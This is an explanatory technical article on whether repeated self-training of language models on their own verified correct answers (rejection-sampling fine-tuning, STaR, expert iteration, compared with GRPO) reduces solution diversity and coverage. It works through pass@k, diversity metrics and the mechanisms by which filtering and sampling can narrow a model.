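# Does repeated training on a model's own correct answers narrow what it can solve?

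## Training a model on its own correct answers

A language model can generate its own training data when a program can check its answers. Developers have the model write many answers to each problem, discard the ones that fail the check, train the model on the rest, and repeat. Researchers call this procedure self-training, self-improvement or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, among other names, and use it mostly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. After training, a single answer from the model is usually more likely to be right.

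In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) put three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters through repeated rounds of training on their own correct answers, and of two related methods. Accuracy on single answers rose, but the solutions became less varied. A test that allows one attempt per problem would miss two different losses, either of which can occur without the other. The model may now use only one route to an answer it once reached by four, or it may never solve a hard problem that it used to solve once in two hundred tries.

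### Sampling and checking

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Token i gets probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is the temperature. The model draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. If one token scores 1 higher than another, it is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 148 times as likely at T = 0.2. In the limit as T goes to zero, the model always takes the top-scoring token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, a hundred attempts at one problem can give a hundred different texts, some right and some wrong. The model's success probability p on a problem is the chance that one such attempt is right.

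The verifier is whatever marks an answer correct or incorrect. In mathematics it usually compares the final number with a reference answer, and in programming it runs unit tests. A proof checker or a second model can also serve as the verifier. Comparing final answers doesn't check the reasoning behind them. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that on a multiple-choice test with five options, a model picks the right one by chance about 20% of the time, regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

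### One round, worked through

Call the model as it stands before this training the base model, and the same model afterwards the trained model. One round then goes as follows:

1. Sample N answers to each training problem. N is often between 32 and 100.
2. Run the verifier and keep the correct answers.
3. Fine-tune: adjust the model's weights so that the kept answers become more probable, given the problem.
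4. Start the next round by sampling from the model that step 3 produced.

In an invented example, a model writes eight answers to this problem: a shop has 4 boxes of 6 pens and sells 9 pens; how many are left? Three answers are wrong: one stops at 24, one makes a multiplication error and ends at 17, and one works out 4 + 6 − 9 = 1. The other five pass because they end in 15, the correct answer. Three of those multiply 4 by 6 and subtract 9, and a fourth adds 6 four times before subtracting. The fifth adds 6 and 9, which makes no sense as a solution but happens to give 15.

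Fine-tuning then maximizes the sum of r × log P(answer | problem) over the eight samples, where r is 1 for an answer that passed and 0 for one that failed. The wrong answers drop out of the sum, so training doesn't directly lower their probability, but it tends to fall anyway because all probabilities must add up to one. In the next round the model is more likely to multiply and subtract, and also somewhat more likely to add 6 and 9. A problem on which all eight answers fail contributes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues noted that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new training problems, because it then has no new examples to train on.

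### What the variants change

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, used an earlier form of this loop to train a neural network to play Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite edges of the board. In each round, a tree search simulated thousands of continuations from a position, using the network's suggestions to find better moves than the network would play alone. A new network learned to imitate the search and then guided the search in the next round. They called this expert iteration, with the search as the expert. The search can find strong lines of play very different from any the network would have chosen. Most work on language models omits the search and trains the model on its own filtered samples. This is also called expert iteration, provided that each round samples from the latest model.

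STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner) differs from the plain loop in how it handles problems the model fails. It shows the model the correct answer as a hint, asks for reasoning that leads there, and then trains on that reasoning with the hint removed. On a commonsense question set, hints raised the share of training problems that STaR used from 69.7% to 86.7%, and test accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On grade-school word problems, they hardly changed accuracy (10.1% without, 10.7% with). *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that hints led to many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments.

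Methods also differ in which correct answers they keep. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) for a single round of training that keeps one correct answer for each distinct list of equations. This rule would cut the five correct pen answers to three, one per method. The lucky answer would remain, and its share of the training data would rise from a fifth to a third. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the rule reduced 53.3 correct answers per question to 5.25 distinct ones, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter version gave 88.7 correct answers per question but only 2.78 distinct ones, and training on them brought no gain, which Yuan and colleagues attributed to the lack of variety.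 The name RFT has since come to mean any supervised training on a model's own accepted answers, with or without duplicates.

Singh and colleagues' method, ReST-EM, repeats the round and caps the number of solutions per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training set. Each round samples answers from the latest model but restarts fine-tuning from the base model's weights, as STaR also does. ReST, the direct predecessor of ReST-EM, continued from the previous round's weights. In a comparison on programming problems, the two approaches did about equally well on the benchmark that supplied the training problems, but restarting did clearly better on a second benchmark. With a restart, one round's changes to the weights affect the next round only through the answers sampled from the updated model.

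Rounds can also be shorter. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes online RFT, which differs from RFT only in drawing its answers from the current model. The two did equally well early in training, but online RFT did much better later, once the current model differed more from the initial one. In *B-STAR* (2024), Zeng, Huang and colleagues used a version with nine rounds of 500 training steps each, and argued that always restarting from the first checkpoint does not scale to large datasets.

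| Method | Answers per problem in each round | What the training uses | Where each round's training starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration in Hex | one tree search per position | the search's choice of moves | from scratch |
| STaR | 1, greedy; a second try with a hint after a failure | all correct answers | original model |
| RFT, as in Yuan and colleagues | 100, at temperature 0.7 | one correct answer per list of equations, plus the original solutions | pre-trained model (one round only) |
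| ReST-EM | 32 (mathematics) or 64 (code), at 0.7 | at most 10 correct answers | base model |
| Online RFT, as in Zeng and colleagues | 32, at 1.0 | correct answers, in one version also filtered by a model that scores each step | previous round's model |

### How reinforcement learning differs

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of verifier but makes more use of its results. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as making correct samples more likely and incorrect ones less likely. RLVR also updates the model continually, so each small batch of answers comes from a slightly newer model.

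The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It samples a group of answers to one problem and weights each by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the pen example, with five of eight correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29, whereas RFT would give them 1 and 0. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get about +2.65 and each wrong answer about −0.38, so GRPO reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly than a common one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

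How much these differences matter depends on the version of RFT. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model on correct answers only, with fresh samples at every iteration. The model averaged 52.3% across three benchmarks, or 56.1% with a correction for drift between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained, compared with 56.3% for GRPO. The gap is wider with fewer refreshes. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared the methods on synthetic counting problems, refreshing the sampling model 3 times for repeated RFT and 300 times for GRPO. The base model scored 67.3%, one round of RFT 66.9%, three rounds 70.1%, and GRPO 77.8%. The experiment covered only one task family and one small model, but poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the gap, because Chaudhry tuned RFT over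 27 runs and did not tune GRPO.

Most experiments that test for narrowing by giving base and trained models hundreds of attempts per problem use RLVR models. Every trained model in Yue and colleagues' main comparison was trained with reinforcement learning, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also studies RLVR. This is probably because reinforcement learning became the dominant way to train reasoning models after DeepSeek-R1, and other groups had already released checkpoints to test. RFT is still in use. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a frequent choice for mathematical reasoning, and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) reports using it after GRPO to merge the skills of several specialized teacher models into one model.

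Applying the RLVR results to expert iteration is therefore an inference. It has some support, since neither method can reinforce a solution the model never samples, but the effect could be larger or smaller with expert iteration. Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone quickly lowered the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, and that GRPO overtook this method later in training. This suggests that expert iteration might narrow a model faster. However, expert iteration often runs for only a few rounds and may restart from the base weights each time, which could limit the narrowing. Singh and colleagues' trained model also beat its base model at every number of attempts they plotted.

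### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, both averaged over the problems in a test. For a single problem with success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex models, gave the estimator now in general use. Draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

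1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. Suppose one of eight samples is correct and k is 4. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four samples, and C(7, 4) = 35 of them leave the correct one out, so the estimate is 1 − 35/70 = 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to put the observed rate of 1/8 into the formula for known p, which gives 1 − (7/8)^4, or about 0.41. On average the shortcut comes out too low. When k equals n, the estimate is 1 for any problem with at least one correct sample and 0 for the rest, and its average is the model's coverage: the share of problems it solved at least once.

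The best sampling temperature depends on k, the number of attempts pass@k allows. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where more varied samples help. Yue and colleagues sampled both base and trained models at 0.6.

Chen and colleagues also show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average pass@1 over these three is about 0.36. With a hundred attempts, the model almost certainly solves the first two and has about a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is about 0.80. If training raised the second problem's probability from 0.17 to 0.6 and lowered the third's from 0.005 to zero, pass@1 would rise to 0.50 but pass@100 would fall to 0.67.

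## Why pass@k is not a measure of diversity

In the example above, pass@100 fell because the model lost its rare successes on the hardest of the three problems. The calculation used only the three success probabilities, so the result would have been the same whether the model had one way of solving each problem or twenty.

### Ten routes or one

Suppose two models each solve a problem half the time. Model A spreads its correct answers over ten routes, each with probability 0.05, while model B uses the same route whenever it succeeds. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one attempt succeeds, so the two models have the same pass@k at every k. Both score 0.5 at k = 1, about 0.94 at k = 4 and about 0.999 at k = 10. Counting distinct correct routes shows the difference. In k samples, model A uses on average 10 × (1 − 0.95^k) correct routes, which is about 4 in 10 samples and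 8 in 32, while model B uses at most one.

Researchers often use pass@k at large k to check that training hasn't made a model's answers less varied. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that the formula can't provide that check.

Variety can still raise pass@k if someone steers the attempts instead of drawing them independently and in the same way, as the formula assumes. Suppose a problem has two approaches, one that works 80% of the time for a given model and one that never works, and nobody knows which is which. Picking one approach at random and using it for all four attempts succeeds with probability of about 0.50. Using each approach twice succeeds with probability 0.96. In a similar experiment, reported in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prompted each of three models with different solution plans and compared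 sets of answers of equal size. Sets that covered more approaches had a higher pass@k.

### How a crossover arises

A test averages pass@k over many problems, and one model can have the higher average at small k while another has it at large k. This can happen with only two problems. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.30 and a hard one with probability 0.01, and training raises the first probability to 0.60 and lowers the second to 0.0001.

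| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.487 |
| 7 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 0.638 | 0.502 |
| 256 | 0.962 | 0.513 |

The curves cross at seven attempts, and the base model leads from eight on. Training doubled the success rate on the easy problem, but that advantage fades quickly because the base model has usually solved it too after a few attempts. The lower success rate on the hard problem shows only when there are enough attempts for the base model's 1% chance to matter. The base model needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and the trained model needs about 6,900. The trained model's probability is still above zero, so its curve would also approach 1 with tens of thousands of attempts.

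None of this depends on how many different ways the model solves a problem. The trained model could have learned several new ways to solve the easy problem without moving the crossover.

### Losing routes, problems or errors

People use "narrowing" for at least three changes, which can happen separately. In the pen problem from the previous section, a model might stop adding 6 four times and always multiply. It has then lost one way of solving the problem, but its pass@k stays the same if its success probability does. A model might also become much less likely to solve some other problem. That lowers pass@k on that problem, and coverage falls once the model no longer solves it within the budget of samples. Or the model might stop giving the wrong answers 24, 17 and 1. This makes its outputs less varied, but that is usually the purpose of the training.

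Variety among errors does matter for majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer from a set of samples. If a model is right 40% of the time, the vote is usually right when the other 60% is scattered over a dozen wrong answers, but usually wrong when it all falls on one. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports signs of such concentrated errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For every version of Olmo 3 tested, a vote over 16 samples scored lower than a single answer.

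Varied errors are easy to mistake for varied solutions. *QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new reinforcement learning algorithm and compares it with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. As an illustration, it prints three answers from each trained model to a question about how many cubic polynomials of a certain form have three distinct integer roots. The GSPO model's three answers are nearly word for word the same, and all give 4. The other model's answers give 6, 3 and 5, and the paper presents them as genuinely diverse solution paths. The correct answer is 5. All six attempts look for triples of integers whose product is −6, one of them by writing a program. Much of the extra variety in this example therefore comes from different mistakes.

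### Measures of variety and what they miss

Entropy is the most common measure of spread. For a set of options with probabilities q, it is minus the sum of q × ln q. It is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. Token entropy applies this to the model's choice of next token and averages over all positions. It doesn't distinguish a choice between two methods from a choice between "so" and "thus". Answer entropy applies the formula to final answers. The eight pen answers were 15 five times and 24, 17 and 1 once each, which gives an entropy of about 1.07. Among the five correct answers it is zero, however many methods they use. A count of distinct final answers also misses differences in method, and *DIVE* (2025), a paper on keeping variety during repeated self-training, notes that such a count mainly reflects variety among incorrect solutions.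 Answer entropy and the count of distinct answers also tend to fall when a model becomes more accurate.

Distinct equations, a measure that Wu and colleagues introduced, comes closer to the method. It extracts every equation from a model's answers and takes the share that are unique. The five correct pen answers contain nine equations, of which four are different: 4 × 6 = 24, 24 − 9 = 15, 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, and the meaningless 6 + 9 = 15. The score is 4/9. *DIVE* instead counts distinct sequences of equations, of which there are three here. Researchers have followed distinct equations over successive rounds of training, but the measure has clear weaknesses. The same argument with its algebra rearranged counts as new, an argument in words doesn't count at all, and a lucky guess counts as much as a sound solution. (A stricter version of pass@k, called CoT-Pass@K, addresses lucky guesses by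 also checking the reasoning.)

Other measures compare whole texts. Some count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n words or tokens. Embedding measures use a separate model to turn each answer into a vector, then subtract the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors from one. The two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. On a creative writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that training raised an n-gram score from 0.23 to 0.80 as the wording became more varied, but lowered embedding diversity from 0.54 to 0.20 as the stories became more similar.

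Lee, Kim and colleagues tested such measures against human judgement in mathematics. Annotators with engineering-related degrees decided whether the correct solutions in each of 80 pairs used the same approach. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed on 80% of the pairs. Both an n-gram measure and an embedding measure sometimes placed solutions with the same approach far apart and solutions with different approaches close together. One reason is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, such as restated conditions and answer formatting, and the median word overlap was 61.2%. Paraphrasing also distorts the results. Small local rewrites, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to make solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches.

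In a larger test that also covered distinct equations, the measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two. They were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

Lee, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, sort correct solutions into groups by approach. Its groupings matched human labels on 85% of pairs of solutions. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, pass@32 on a set of olympiad problems rose from 60.3% to 64.4%, while the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions, measured on a different, easier set of problems, fell from 2.30 to 1.79. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7% and the number of approaches fell from 1.96 to 1.76. This shows that one training run can increase a model's coverage and reduce its range of methods,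 though not that both changes happen on the same problems. The conclusions held when a second language model, Claude Sonnet 5, did the sorting.

Two further measures extend pass@k. Zeng and colleagues considered pass@k noisy because one correct sample is enough to pass, so they defined Pass@K-S, which measures whether K samples include at least S unique correct responses. The result depends on what counts as unique. If unique responses must use different methods, the eight pen answers pass at S = 3 and fail at S = 4. If they only need different text, they could pass at S = 5. A model can also fail Pass@K-S either because its success probability is low or because it repeats itself, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

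*QUATRO* introduced the Unique Correct Count, UCC@k, the expected number of different correct solutions in k samples. It groups the correct answers into clusters, applies the pass@k estimator to each cluster, counting only that cluster's members as correct, and adds up the results. If the pen answers form three clusters by method, with three, one and one members, UCC@4 is 0.93 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.93, while the pass@4 estimate is 1. Lee, Lyou and colleagues warn that at small k the measure mostly reflects correctness, because a few samples can't include answers from many clusters, and they focus on k of 32 and above.

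Models with nearly the same pass@k can have very different UCC@k. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a small model trained with GRPO had a pass@256 of 90.0%, and the same model trained with a related algorithm called GPG had 90.4%. Their UCC@256 scores were 16 and 73. However, the answers are clustered by the similarity of their wording (using TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight). Few competition problems have 73 different solutions, so many of these clusters are probably rewordings, and the difference between the two models may be mostly in phrasing.

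### GRPO and RFT compared on the same model

Rath and colleagues compared pass@k with several diversity measures in one training experiment. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. The training set was 1,500 grade-school math problems from GSM8K on which the model got between one and seven of eight sampled answers right.

They trained it in three ways: with GRPO, with RFT on only the shortest correct answer out of eight, and with the same RFT plus a penalty for drifting from the base model. They ran each method three times with different random seeds, for 187 training steps. The test set was 100 other GSM8K problems, with 32 samples per problem.

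| Measure on GSM8K | RFT | RFT with penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in distinct final answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| pass@1 after training | 0.571 | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| pass@8 after training | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.914 |
| pass@32 after training | 0.972 | 0.967 | 0.969 |

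All three diversity measures rose in every RFT run and fell in every GRPO run, yet the methods were indistinguishable at pass@8 and pass@32. Anyone who looked only at those two rows of the table would miss the opposite changes in diversity. The methods may still differ at large k, because a test of this size could have missed a real difference of 0.02 to 0.03.

These diversity measures may mostly reflect wrong answers, and GRPO gave fewer of those. Rath and colleagues checked this in two ways, using two of the three seeds because a logging error had destroyed some of the data. They first compared equal numbers of wrong answers per problem from each model, and GRPO's were only 2 to 3% less varied than RFT's. Most of the gap in distinct final answers was therefore due to the difference in accuracy. They then compared only correct solutions, where the share of distinct three-word sequences was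 0.436 for GRPO and about 0.51 for RFT, a gap of 15%. Cutting all solutions to the same length reduced the gap only to 14%.

That is their best evidence that GRPO narrowed the correct solutions themselves, but it concerns only their wording. Word-based measures tracked human judgements of approach poorly, so it remains unclear whether the GRPO model used fewer methods.

GSM8K is also a weak test at large k because all three methods solve about 97% of the problems within 32 attempts, which leaves little room for a difference. Rath and colleagues therefore ran the models on 100 of the hardest problems in MATH-500, where pass@16 stayed below 0.67. GRPO beat both versions of RFT at one and two attempts, but from four attempts on, the differences were again too small to detect.

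On GSM8K, GRPO raised pass@1 by about 5 percentage points over the base model, and RFT lowered it by 1 to 2. On the hard problems, the base model averaged higher than every trained model at every k. RFT was 3 to 3.5 points below it at one, two and four attempts, which is more than chance would explain. GRPO was 0.7 points below at one attempt and 3.7 points below at 16, differences that could be noise. GRPO's lead over RFT on these problems therefore came from a smaller drop below the base model, but it would have looked like a gain if only the trained models had been compared.

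The experiment covers only one model of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school arithmetic in a single pass over the problems, so it doesn't show what happens when the cycle repeats for several rounds. The RFT recipe is also unusual. Training on one shortest answer per problem made the model slightly less accurate, and a model that gets worse can easily become more varied. The result is therefore poor evidence that successful RFT widens a model's range, and it conflicts with the quick fall in entropy that Xiong and colleagues saw. GRPO's effect on diversity isn't settled either, since Rath and colleagues cite work on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in which GRPO raised token entropy. The experiment does establish that pass@8 and pass@32 can look the same for models whose outputs differ in other ways.

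### How much of the lost variety was error

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of a drop in variety comes from removing wrong answers. They used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The developers turned one 7-billion-parameter base model into a "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering, and an "Instruct" version, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. A third group, "RL-Zero", went through only reinforcement learning.

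The method is to sample 16 outputs per prompt and compute embedding diversity twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. If only errors have disappeared, diversity over the correct outputs should not change. On GSM8K, the Think model's diversity over all outputs fell from 0.172 to 0.051, a drop of 0.121. Over correct outputs it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By this calculation, about 70% of the lost diversity came from narrowing among correct answers and 30% from the removal of errors. Coverage does not reflect this loss, since every version of the model solved between 94% and 97% of these problems within 16 attempts.

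The share of the loss that Karouzos and colleagues attribute to narrowing among correct outputs varies widely between tasks. It is 83% on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions, 57 to 64% on three sets of mathematics problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They report 38% on MBPP, another programming set, but their figures for the final Think and Instruct models imply more than 60%.

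The HumanEval result rests on very little data. Diversity among correct outputs can be measured only on problems with at least two of them, and the base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Its score therefore comes from at most 23 problems, presumably easy ones, while the trained models' scores cover nearly the whole set. Results for code also depend on how diversity is measured. When Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct MBPP programs instead of their text embeddings, diversity fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the Think model.

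These numbers describe final answers, because the researchers removed the Think model's reasoning before measuring. They also come from models that learned largely from other models' outputs. In the Think version, fine-tuning on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two other models removed an average of 62% of the base model's embedding diversity across 15 tasks. Reinforcement learning then restored 4 points. But in the Instruct version, reinforcement learning removed a further 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K.

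The RL-Zero models' training is the closest to training on a model's own checked answers, and these models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. In the one trained on mathematics, diversity among correct GSM8K answers fell from 0.135 to 0.124. But that model also learned much less than the Think model. Its accuracy on single answers rose from 56% to 61%, while the Think model's was 93%.

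## How filtering for correct answers can narrow a model

Karouzos and colleagues found some loss of variety among correct answers even in models trained only by reinforcement learning. Filtering for correctness removes only wrong answers and by itself leaves the proportions of the different correct answers unchanged, so any narrowing among correct answers must come from another part of the procedure.

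### The ideal case

Suppose a model gives answer y to a problem with probability old(y), and its success probability is p. Its developer draws unlimited samples, keeps every correct one, and trains until the model reproduces the kept answers in exactly their proportions. The new model is then

new(y) = old(y) / p if y is correct, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the eight pen answers give the model's exact probabilities: 0.375 for multiplying, 0.125 for adding 6 four times, 0.125 for the lucky 6 + 9, and 0.375 for wrong answers. Dividing the first three by their sum, p = 0.625, gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying remains three times as likely as repeated addition. In a second round p is 1, so the division changes nothing. Coverage can't fall either, because any problem with p above zero now has a success probability of 1.

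Reinforcement learning has the same ideal solution if it includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where KL(q‖r) is the sum of q(y) × log(q(y)/r(y)) over all answers. It is zero when q and r are the same and grows as they separate. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the distribution that maximizes expected reward minus the penalty is

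new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Every correct answer gets the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, so the ratios between correct answers again stay fixed. Wrong answers keep some probability, which shrinks as β does. As Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a model that starts at p = 0.5 ends at 0.9 if β is about 0.45, while a model that starts at 0.1 needs a β of about 0.23. As β goes to zero, the solution approaches the ideal filter. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one is the closest to the base model, at a KL divergence of −log p.

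If β is exactly zero, however, the objective does not favour that distribution. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a model that always gives the same correct answer and one that varies among a hundred correct answers get the same perfect score, so where the model ends up depends on the course of training. This matters because some recent RLVR recipes drop the penalty.

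### Too few samples

Real training uses a limited number of samples. Suppose each round draws N correct answers and refits the model exactly to them. Diversity here is the chance that two correct answers from the model take different routes, which equals 1 minus the sum of the routes' squared shares. After the refit, two answers from the new model trace back to the same one of the N draws with probability 1/N, and then they take the same route. Otherwise they trace back to two independent draws from the old model, so they differ as often as two of the old model's correct answers did. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round.

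With N = 8, about 51% of the original diversity is left after five rounds, and with N = 100, about 95%. A route that makes up 5% of correct answers is missing from a sample of eight with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. If the model is then refit exactly to that sample, the route's probability falls to zero and it never returns. N includes only correct answers, so diversity falls fastest on hard problems. For example, if a model draws 32 samples on a problem it solves a quarter of the time, N is about 8.

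This is the Wright–Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how gene variants disappear from small populations by chance. Gilestro (2026) applies it to chains of models in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. A route's expected share next round equals its share now, but one route eventually takes over. According to *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), each route's probability of taking over equals its starting share, so the 5% route would take over in one run out of twenty.

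A language model probably loses variety through this effect more slowly than the illustrative calculation suggests. Neural networks don't fit their training data exactly. Gilestro trained small sequence-generating networks in such a loop and found that they gave some probability to items missing from their data, so they narrowed more slowly than the formula predicts. An image-generating network did the opposite. A language model also trains on thousands of problems at once. If a method works on many of them, the training data will include examples of it even when it is missing from the eight answers to one problem.

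### Small steps

Training in many small gradient steps can also favour the more common route. Lochab and colleagues analyze GRPO in a toy model where each answer has its own adjustable score. Because the common route appears more often in each batch, its score is raised more, and the expected probability ratio between two correct routes widens at every step. In their simulation with three correct outputs, the one that was initially most likely ended up with nearly all the probability. When all outputs started equally likely, an arbitrary one became dominant.

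The effect can be large. Suppose a toy model of this kind has two correct routes, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, and one wrong answer with probability 0.60. If training follows the expected gradient of p, the ratio between the two correct routes grows from 3:1 to about 8:1 by the time p reaches 0.9.

In ordinary RFT, which trains on a fixed set of answers, the ratio widens at first, but the data still contain the two routes at 3:1, so training returns to that ratio if it runs long enough. With fresh samples at every step, the data shift along with the model, so the ratio has no fixed value to return to. For this reason, online RFT and RLVR might narrow a model more than one long round of RFT does.

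How much small steps matter depends on how they are modeled. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, use a type of gradient that measures the size of a step by the change in probabilities instead of scores. In their analysis, GRPO has no built-in preference among correct answers and narrows only through random differences between batches. Their conclusion that STaR ends in a winner-takes-all collapse comes from how they model STaR, not from filtering itself. In their equation, the more common of two correct answers keeps gaining even when the model is already always right, whereas an ideal refit to the model's correct answers would change nothing at that point.

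### Sampling below temperature 1

RFT often samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers more likely even before filtering. If temperature acts on whole answers, it raises each answer's probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales, so a 2:1 preference between two correct routes becomes 2.7:1 in the samples. The trained model learns that ratio, and the next round increases it again. After t rounds, the ratio is 2 to the power (1/0.7)^t.

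| Rounds | Expected diversity left, N = 8 | Expected diversity left, N = 32 | Ratio of two routes, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2:1 |
| 1 | 88% | 97% | 2.7:1 |
| 2 | 77% | 94% | 4.1:1 |
| 3 | 67% | 91% | 7.5:1 |
| 4 | 59% | 88% | 18:1 |
| 5 | 51% | 85% | 62:1 |

The less common route falls from a third of correct answers to under 2% in five rounds. This happens even with unlimited samples and always favours the more common route, unlike the loss from small samples. Restarting from the base weights each round doesn't prevent it, because the sharpened ratio is in the training data.

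In practice, temperature acts on one token at a time, so the table's last column is also only an illustration. It fits best when a single early word decides between two routes. The result could be quite different if a route's low probability comes from many small choices of wording. Stopping training before the model matches its data would also slow the sharpening.

Some developers also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a set total probability. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, sampled at temperature 0.7 with a top-p of 0.9. Suppose three routes begin with different words, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The first two together exceed 0.9, so the sampler never draws the third, however many answers the developer requests.

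### Choosing among correct answers

The ideal result also requires the developer to treat all correct answers alike. If the procedure keeps answer y with weight w(y), the new model's probability of giving y is proportional to old(y) × w(y). The ratios between correct answers stay fixed only if w is the same for all of them, and any difference compounds with each round. If unit tests or an answer parser accept one correct route every time but another only 80% of the time, perhaps because of its formatting, the second route's probability relative to the first falls by about two thirds in five rounds.

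Keeping only the shortest correct answer imposes a much stronger preference. Suppose one route is always shorter than the others and makes up 30% of correct answers. If eight correct answers are sampled, the shortest uses this route unless none of the eight do, so the route's share rises to 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, in a single round. Rath and colleagues used such a rule and saw no fall in diversity, but their measures didn't identify which route each answer took.

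Yuan and colleagues' rule of keeping one answer per list of equations works against narrowing because it raises the share of rare routes, including those that reach the correct answer by luck. Singh and colleagues keep at most ten answers per problem. If they choose these at random, the expected shares stay the same, but N cannot exceed ten, so an exact refit would lose at least 10% of the expected diversity each round.

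Developers sometimes rank answers by a score and keep a fixed top fraction. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that samples kept this way still follow the distribution that solves a KL-penalized objective, but with a reshaped reward. If the score depends on style as well as correctness, the model will come to favour the higher-scoring style.

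### Hard problems drop out of the data

Filtering can remove whole problems from a round of training, as well as some of the ways to solve a given problem. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, all eight samples will be wrong 92% of the time, and the problem will add nothing to that round. With 64 samples, this still happens 53% of the time.

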